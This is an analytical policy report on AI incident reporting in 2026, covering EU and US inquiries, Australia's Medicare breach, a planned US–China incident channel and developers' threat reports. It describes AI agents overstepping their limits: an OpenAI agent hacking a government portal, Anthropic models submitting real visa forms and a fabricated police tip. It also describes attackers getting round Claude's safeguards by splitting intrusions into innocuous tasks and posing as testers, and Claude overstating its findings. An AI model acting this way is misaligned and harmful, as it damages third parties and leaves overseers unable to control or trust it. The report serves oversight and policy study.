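The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, but the Commission did not publicly name the recipients. In October, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose voluntary disclosures the Commission had judged insufficient. The AI Office asked both companies for information on the same three subjects.

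As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach, imposed no penalty, and not made public whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still described OpenAI's duty to report the intrusion as unclear. The inquiry may settle that question, but a broad reading of the Act could also lead to the first court cases over it.

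### Anthropic's visa applications and police tip

In July, Anthropic began searching old test logs. The search initially covered more than 140,000 runs and found the three breaches Anthropic disclosed that month. It focused on cybersecurity tests in which the models should have had no internet access. Anthropic then extended the search to tests that deliberately allowed internet access and to internal use of its models. On 9 October it published a set of less serious cases.

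In one test, an unreleased research model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, and the model then found and submitted the real form. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted forms several times, expecting a further confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

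Anthropic did not name the agencies involved, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cited a State Department official who said Anthropic's models had submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and another in May 2026. All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The applications probably came from the tests in Anthropic's report, but this has not been confirmed.

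Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about 13 months after the first 19 applications and between four and five months after the last. It told federal officials about the applications on 8 October. The State Department had the forms throughout but seems not to have realised that an AI model had sent them.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site that invites information about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic had told it not to log in or share personal information, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. The site flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

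Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police account in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police, 81 days in total. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic completed technical checks, which would make the notice delay ten days.

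The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring would have shortened it much more than a stricter notice rule would have. The remaining nine days, which were within Anthropic's control, would have met California's 15-day limit but not the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois.

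None of the state laws would have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the deception clause covers only deception aimed at the developer. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that even Pennsylvania's law against false reports to the police refers to "a person".

Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and said Haiku seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. That may explain the model's behaviour, but the police still received what looked like a witness statement. Anthropic has cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

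### The federal response

The Super Intelligence Force is a new federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On the day Anthropic published its report, the task force demanded that AI companies "immediately disclose incidents" involving their models and repair any harm, and it called the process "not optional".

It is unclear whether the demand is legally binding. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, and the task force did not specify a penalty for not reporting them. It is also unclear whether a company that must report "immediately" may check its findings first, as Anthropic seems to have done before it told the police. Companies may still comply because they fear a hostile administration, but this pressure gives them little guidance on which events to report.

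The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October 2026. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, to build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

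CNA reported that Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November. The administration's account of the meeting did not mention a finished standard.

A federal standard could also reduce what the states learn. California may allow a developer to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of SB 53's reporting rules if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent, even if they don't require any report to California. If Michael's standards qualified, developers could report only to the federal government, and California would depend on federal officials for the information. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal document must also require independent audits.

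### Federal definitions without a federal duty

On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation: the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISSI. According to the National Law Review's summary, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set to define the task or preserve human oversight. The agencies' definition of a near miss includes both reasonably foreseeable and imminent risks of such an incident.

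These definitions set no minimum for deaths or damage, and the Hugging Face intrusion clearly meets the first one. OpenAI's first warning, on 26 May, would qualify at least as a near miss, since the agents were already reaching the internet. The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had not forbidden Haiku to submit forms, so the answer depends on whether Haiku crossed an implicit limit and whether one false tip was "significant".

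The definitions exclude actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in material an agent reads. A company would therefore have to establish why an agent misbehaved before classifying the event, and finding the cause can take much longer than finding out what the agent did.

After an incident, the agencies recommend that a company:

- Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target.
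- Share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' security staff, and lessons with other companies involved in developing or testing the model.
- Meet all legal reporting duties, including those to CISA and law enforcement.
- Then voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, concentrating on the agents' unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them.
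- Share information publicly where a rule requires it, within any deadline.

This would give the government better evidence than the short reports that California and Illinois require, but a company could skip the voluntary reports without breaking any law.

### Who may read the reports

Developers and the public can submit reports confidentially through a state portal, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Hugging Face could therefore have reported the intrusion itself. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

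The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Illinois has almost the same rule, and both states exempt the reports from public records requests.

Neither law requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident about it, and neither gives victims or other developers a right to see the report. A developer whose agents broke into a company's systems could report the incident to California on time and in full without telling the company.

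The public will see only anonymised and aggregated information. California must produce annual reports from 1 January 2027, and Illinois must produce its first by 1 January 2029. If no breakout has met the definition of a critical safety incident, California's first report could include no breakouts from 2026, and readers might wrongly conclude that little went wrong that year.

### GovAI's seven proposals

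In GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, Zaheed Kara argues that existing rules do not ensure that developers report serious failures or learn from them. He recommends that governments:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
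4. Require more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reporting by piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of reporting.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and ensure that the industry shares the lessons.

The proposal on testing and internal use would change more in Europe than in California, where SB 53 already covers unreleased models and its report form includes a question about internal use. The Hugging Face intrusion did not meet California's reporting threshold because it caused too little harm, but in the EU its origin in a test is one of the main points of dispute.

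Hugging Face detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI discovered its own role in it. That gap might have been shorter if the agents' traffic had carried an identifier that Hugging Face could look up, because Hugging Face could then have contacted OpenAI sooner. An agent trying to hide might remove the identifier, so the developer would need to add it somewhere the agent could not reach.

Anthropic took 13 months to find the first visa applications, which is a good argument for rules on preserving data. If it had deleted its test transcripts after a year, it might never have found them. Retention rules therefore need to require developers to keep data for longer than they have already taken to detect incidents.

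Checks on repairs would have been useful in early July. Days before the attack, OpenAI resumed cyber tests after fixing only some of the weaknesses its agents had exploited. A regulator might have delayed those tests by asking for evidence that the fixes worked, if it had the staff to assess that evidence.

### Overload, legal exposure and trade secrets

The strength of the Frontier Model Forum's objection that reports could overwhelm regulators depends on what companies must report. No state agency could usefully read reports on the tens of thousands of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining in September, but it could easily read a report on each of the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its first search.

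*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and draws lessons from nine case studies in safety-critical industries. It considers how compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. For AI, governments could require a prompt individual report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system or takes control of an internal one, even if nobody is hurt. Minor cases, such as a form submitted by mistake, could go into a periodic count, perhaps alongside the summaries that large developers already send California. Officials could then still spot patterns without investigating each case.

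Compulsory reporting could still discourage companies from looking for near misses. Regulators should therefore require companies to search their logs regularly, and should not treat a high number of near misses as proof of poor safety.

Legal exposure is a more serious objection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that developers hesitate to disclose information that could increase their legal exposure, and recommends safe harbours for companies that take part in a reporting scheme. The National Law Review's summary provides some evidence for this concern. In it, a law firm expects the new federal definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, and suggests running investigations under lawyers' direction where appropriate to preserve legal protections. Reports from investigations run this way are likely to be less candid.

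Immunity for the incident itself would go too far because it would weaken a developer's incentive to prevent break-ins and could leave a victim without compensation. A narrower rule could stop courts from using the report as evidence against the developer but let them use all other evidence. The protection should lapse if the developer reports late or omits facts it knew. Otherwise, developers could be protected without giving the authorities useful information.

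The Super Intelligence Force has discussed similar protection for critical infrastructure operators, such as banks and energy companies, that disclose attacks and weaknesses. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some of the defensive monitoring that supports such disclosures, but it was due to expire in December 2026. Safe harbours for AI developers would do little to help victims of AI-driven attacks if they became more reluctant to share their own evidence.

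The objection that reporting exposes trade secrets is weak where reports are as short and confidential as California's. Independent investigations pose a greater risk to developers, because raw transcripts can reveal how a company trains and tests its models. But the lessons other companies need are often much less sensitive. A regulator could have warned the industry about Irregular's mistake with the web domain without revealing anything about a client's model.

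## The Australian Medicare breach and the US–China incident channel

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. No Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach, and the government did not know about it until OpenAI sent an email in September. Also in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. This channel would also depend on developers, because a government cannot pass on a warning about an incident that its own developers have missed or kept to themselves.

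### How Australia found out

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregated data, and retrieved public and non-public files.

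OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs, a search it began after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date (2026, eastern Australia) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
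| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the digital intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Published dates differ partly because of time zones. The break-in happened at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, which was 9 September in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* uses the Californian date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email, which makes the gap look a day too long. Dates also differ depending on what counts as telling the government. OpenAI gave notice on 10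 September, but nobody in the prime minister's office knew until 19 September.

OpenAI may have found the breach before it wrote the record, so it took at most 54 days to detect the breach and then at least 29 days to give notice. Anthropic took longer to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, but told the police within about ten days of finding it.

OpenAI sent the email to an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. OpenAI's security team explained that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

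The email went unread for about 35 hours, until a daily check of the inbox. Staff began validating the flaw after the weekend and rated the incident as low impact. The agency had not contacted the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when a ministerial adviser asked whether it had done so and explained that "we will get asked when they were advised".

These delays left the server exposed. OpenAI knew of a working way into it for at least four weeks before telling its owner, and the portal then stayed online for more than five days. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said that AI had cut the time between someone detecting a weakness and someone exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Even if 10 hours is far too low, another attacker had plenty of time to find the same flaw.

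### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI said its models had been looking up answers and statistics for questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company found no evidence that the models had accessed patient records. The information they did access included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

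This explains what the agent was doing, but not why OpenAI took four weeks to send an email or why it chose a public inbox. OpenAI had better contacts, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in California about a week before the email. By then the company's security team had known of the breach for about three weeks, though Altman may not have. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, reports that Altman acknowledged problems with protocols when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later raised the breach with him.

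At first, Australia had little evidence of the extent of the damage beyond OpenAI's own account. On 18 September, officials told the minister responsible for Services Australia that there was no evidence of access to patient records or credentials, which closely matched the assurances in OpenAI's email. Services Australia staff were still checking their own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. Albanese later announced a forensic investigation with help from the Signals Directorate.

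The Australian government also delayed telling the public. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff noticed press reports that OpenAI planned to publish some incidents within six business days and others within 12. The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about Medicare without mutual consent. Albanese, who was in New York, announced the breach on 24 September, five days after his office learned of it.

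### The 18 recommendations

Albanese set up an urgent review, and his government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the main ones:

- Mandatory safety and security standards for AI developers.
- A new regulator that can impose significant penalties and test models independently.
- Compulsory reporting of breaches and other harms caused by AI, within a set time. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties.
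- Possible criminal penalties for serious breaches of the rules. These could include an offence of failing to prevent harm, for a company that did not take reasonable steps to stop its model causing it.

The government has not said how long companies will have to report. Albanese said national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would specify how companies must notify the government, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. For now, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

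OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty over the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

A reporting deadline and a proper address would deal with the 29 days and the unread email, but not with the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. The proposed offence might help with those if courts counted monitoring an agent as one of the reasonable steps. But most of the evidence for a prosecution would be in OpenAI's logs in the United States, so Australia would need the company's cooperation or help from the American government.

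A deadline for companies also would not have shortened the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. The AI Safety Institute, which tests and analyses new models, could have judged the agent's behaviour better than a team looking for a software flaw. There have been calls to give the institute more money and staff, but it also needs to hear about incidents as soon as another agency does.

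### What the United States and China agreed

The two governments had already held talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024. Four people who attended said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser during the talks, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Later in 2024, both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The idea of an emergency channel returned in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

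On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI, Reuters reported in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and placed it under the two countries' existing trade consultation mechanism, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

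The two governments announced the channel at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
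| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Neither text defines an incident, which probably matters more than the difference in names.

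On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

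It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for that month.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. The claim therefore rests on one American official's account, and he has an interest in presenting the trip as a success.

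### What each government could send

Each government needs to know about an incident before it can warn the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents domestically. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the work.

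No federal law clearly entitles the American government to that information, so it depends on voluntary reports, pressure from the Super Intelligence Force and whatever state officials choose to pass on. It has technical staff at CAISSI and the National Security Agency who could assess a report. But Bessent leads the dialogue, so the Treasury would need a quick way to reach them.

China has stronger formal powers over AI services offered to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider under inspection to explain its training data and algorithms and to give regulators technical assistance. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. The agent that broke into Medicare was an internal system doing research, so a Chinese counterpart might fall outside the measures. Chinese officials could probably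 still get answers from a domestic company by asking, but they would first have to know about the incident.

Neither government could say much about an attack that used an open-weight model, because the developer would have no logs of it. If someone used a Chinese open-weight model against an American company, Beijing might truthfully reply that it did not know who was running the model.

The threshold for using the channel would determine how many incidents it covers. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under that rule, a break-in like the one at Medicare would call for a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That would exclude incidents like the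 Medicare breach and probably the one at Hugging Face. A high threshold would make the channel easier to agree on and prevent trivial alerts, but it would give the two governments little practice in using the channel before an emergency.

The commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that Beijing wants detailed rules. It cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said the two countries planned to make progress on specific problems in November. It lists which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and calls for consequences when a government fails to report one. Those consequences would be hard to apply, since the accuser would need to prove that the other government had known about the incident.

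### Would the channel prevent a crisis?

The best argument for the channel is that it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had belonged to a Chinese laboratory, Washington could have asked Beijing about them through the channel before deciding how to respond. Beijing might have had no immediate answer, since OpenAI needed a week to recognise its own agents. But a prompt promise to investigate, followed by a finding that both sides could examine, would still have given American officials a reason to wait.

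Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still sees value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence and understand the risks.

The channel would be a poor source of information about AI hazards, though, because a developer would decide what to tell its government and the government would decide what to tell its rival. Since the channel is linked to trade talks, the governments would also be tempted to withhold a warning or time it for advantage. On 16 November, days before Bessent spoke about what the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips.

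Warnings would also be hard to check. Australia, a close American ally, could arrange a call with OpenAI's security team and compare the company's account with its own logs. China and the United States could hardly expect the same access to each other's developers. A government that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent, and the victim would have only its own records to check that claim against.

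A more detailed warning would be easier to check, but it would also reveal more. Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their records through details such as the name of an internal server. If rival governments shared details like that, they could expose how a laboratory tests its unreleased models and what those models can do. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a way into a government server that was still online, and a rival's intelligence service could have used that information.

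The two governments could reduce this problem by sending information in stages. In the first message, the sender could identify the affected system, give the time of the activity and state whether it believes the activity was accidental. It could send technical evidence once the victim had fixed the vulnerability. The first message might be enough to prevent a hasty response, and the victim could start searching its own logs while it waited for the evidence.

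## Misuse that developers find in their own traffic

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. It named the group GTG-1002, after "Generative Threat Group", its internal label for people who misuse AI. The group's operators chose their targets and lied to Claude about the purpose of the work, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Almost everything the public knows about the GTG-1002 campaign comes from Anthropic.

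### How Anthropic found the campaign

Anthropic reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the operators built a framework around Claude Code, its programming tool. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. These tricks hid the campaign long enough to get it started, but its sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic does not say what kind of alert went off or when the campaign began, so it is unknown how long detection took.

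Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detection.

Anthropic does not explain how it linked the accounts, which matters because some links are much stronger than others. Two accounts that share a payment card probably belong together, but two that send similar prompts may just be using the same public tool. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic that a single group was behind all the activity. Anthropic is only slightly more specific about the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it says it identified through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

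### How much Claude did, and to whom

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

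The speed is good evidence that software was driving the attack. The percentage is less reliable, because Anthropic does not say what counts as tactical work or how it measured that work. Anthropic also cannot see from its logs what the operators did away from Claude, such as building the framework. It thinks the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations, and the percentage would not include those teams' work either.

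The campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so a count based on Claude's reports would have been too high. Anthropic did not name the victims, whose records could have confirmed or contradicted the company's account.

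### The case for naming China

Anthropic's full report states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign, while its shorter public summary calls this a high-confidence judgement. The full report gives no grounds for the attribution. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and many of the targets would interest a spy agency, but neither point singles out China, and the operators relied mostly on open-source tools that anyone can download.

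Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack that defenders search for in their own records, such as network addresses, domain names and digital fingerprints of malicious files. Without them, a security company could not check whether the same attackers had reached its clients, or whether they had used servers already linked to a Chinese group.

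There are some good reasons to withhold such details. Common tools leave few distinctive traces, victims may not want to be identified, and a full account of the evidence could help the attackers avoid detection. Anthropic also shared information with authorities and industry partners, who may have been able to check more than the public could. But it could have said what kind of evidence pointed to China without identifying victims or helping the attackers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells AI and ends its account by urging security teams to use AI for defence.

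Anthropic's next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), met part of the criticism in practice. It came out in September 2026 and describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, in much more detail. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. It gives several grounds:

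- One operator spoke Russian and used the handle "JackPoterz".
- The group's methods were consistent with Russian state espionage.
- Its targets were mostly Ukrainian and European government, military and diplomatic bodies, and it stole technology from drone manufacturers.

Anthropic also names the group's malware and includes a section for indicators of compromise. In July, Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods: redirecting hotel guests' Wi-Fi traffic and tricking the guests into installing malware. Other researchers can therefore compare Anthropic's claims with other evidence, though an imitator could copy the methods, and "consistent with" is far from proof. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) still called the campaign "suspected Russia-linked".

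In the same report, Anthropic attributes the November 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored actor. This is more cautious than its original wording, but it may only reflect a change of style, since the report uses "suspected" for most state actors. Anthropic also warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI has given individuals abilities that once required a skilled team. This makes the quality of GTG-1002's work weaker evidence of a state sponsor.

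Publishing indicators may also help defenders less than it used to. GTG-20006's agents tested the group's malware against security products and, if it was detected, rebuilt it until it no longer was. A file's fingerprint could then be out of date before anyone published it, although defenders could still use it to search their old records.

### What each company counts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish threat reports, but they have different evidence and describe it differently.

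| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Use of Claude, compared with public reporting | Use of ChatGPT, plus the websites and social media accounts involved | Use of Gemini, investigations of break-ins at victims, and its own research on attackers |
| What it counts | Selected cases and their victims, and banned accounts in a separate study | Selected operations, with their published output and impact | Attack groups, malware and exploits, including those made with other companies' models |
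| Names | Numbered groups, such as GTG-1002 | Often nicknames for operations, such as "Trolling Stone" | APT numbers for established groups, UNC numbers for unclassified ones |
| Typical wording | "Suspected", "consistent with" | "Likely originating from" | "Suspected", "high confidence" |

None of these counts measures how common misuse is. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. The 832 banned accounts are a better measure of its enforcement, but one person can open many accounts, and improved detection would raise the number even if misuse stayed the same.

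OpenAI concentrates on scams and covert influence operations. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it had banned accounts traced to Russia and Iran, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. It did not say how many accounts it banned or who ultimately ran them. It rated the Russian operation's impact at five, the second-highest level on a scale developed by researchers, because politicians in several countries had probably responded to it publicly. An impact rating is more informative than a count of accounts, since an operation with thousands of accounts may reach nobody.

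The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to write internal progress reports, which gave OpenAI information it probably could not have obtained from public sources. However, OpenAI could not corroborate every claim in the reports, and the operators had asked its models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had not been involved. A developer that took such reports at face value would exaggerate the operation's reach by repeating false claims the operators had made to their superiors.

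OpenAI can be careful about weak links between operations. It found that an account in a Chinese influence operation had posted the same images as accounts in an earlier operation. OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", although it reinforced the impression of one. Readers could have judged Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002 more easily if Anthropic had set out its evidence in the same way.

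Google can see more misuse than other developers because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins for the victims. This lets it find AI-assisted attacks that did not involve its own models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a criminal group's code for getting past two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool. The code exploited a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. Google did not believe that the group had used Gemini, but it had "high confidence" that the group had used an AI model, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that a model seemed to have invented.

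This confidence applies only to whether AI was used. A program's style can suggest that a model wrote it, but it is much weaker evidence of which model, and little evidence of who asked for it. Readers should check what a statement of high confidence covers before comparing it with another company's.

Google's reports also show how quickly a negative finding can go out of date. In September 2026 Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November it announced that it had found one. The system, called exploit_agent, compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, identified what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it with no human involved. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and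 launching exploits* (2026) reports that the evidence came from a server the operator had left exposed. A more careful operator could have run a similar system months earlier without Google finding out.

The comments in one of exploit_agent's configuration files were in Russian, and the targets seemed to be French websites. The comments are a clue to the operator's language, but neither detail shows that any government was involved.

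### What a developer cannot see

A developer sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own service. Attackers can exploit this by dividing the work among several companies. In September 2026 Google described a Chinese-linked espionage group that used a switching tool to send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. exploit_agent was also connected to models from several providers. Influence operations also divide their work this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. OpenAI could see the prompts but would have had to find the videos elsewhere.

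The group GTG-1002 hid its purpose by splitting an attack into harmless-looking tasks, but Anthropic could still detect the pattern because all the tasks went to Claude. If the group had sent the scanning to one developer, the exploit to a second and the stolen data to a third, each developer would have had much less evidence of an attack.

The account holder may also be a victim. According to Anthropic's September report, criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The logs would have linked those attacks to the company that owned the key. In 2026 Mandiant investigated several cases in which attackers ran up bills on stolen AI access, totalling $1 million in the worst cases. Resellers offer stolen access on underground markets, so the person using a key is often not the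 one who stole it.

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in developers' monitoring. According to the Israeli news site ynet, Google reported in September 2026 that UNC6508, a Chinese espionage group, was breaking into organisations' cloud systems and installing open models there. This gave the group free computing power and let it avoid the monitoring that commercial developers apply to their services. Only the victims could have noticed, from the extra load on their machines.

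A June 2026 University of Toronto study of AI-driven worms, programs that spread themselves between computers, points to the same gap. If a worm runs an open-weight model on the machines it infects, no developer has an account to ban or a log to search.

Threat reports based on developers' own traffic are biased towards people who use commercial models. If Anthropic and OpenAI improve their monitoring, the most careful attackers have more reason to switch to open-weight models, and the two companies could find fewer cases while attacks increase. A fall in reported misuse is therefore only weak evidence that safeguards are working.

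### Counting from public sources

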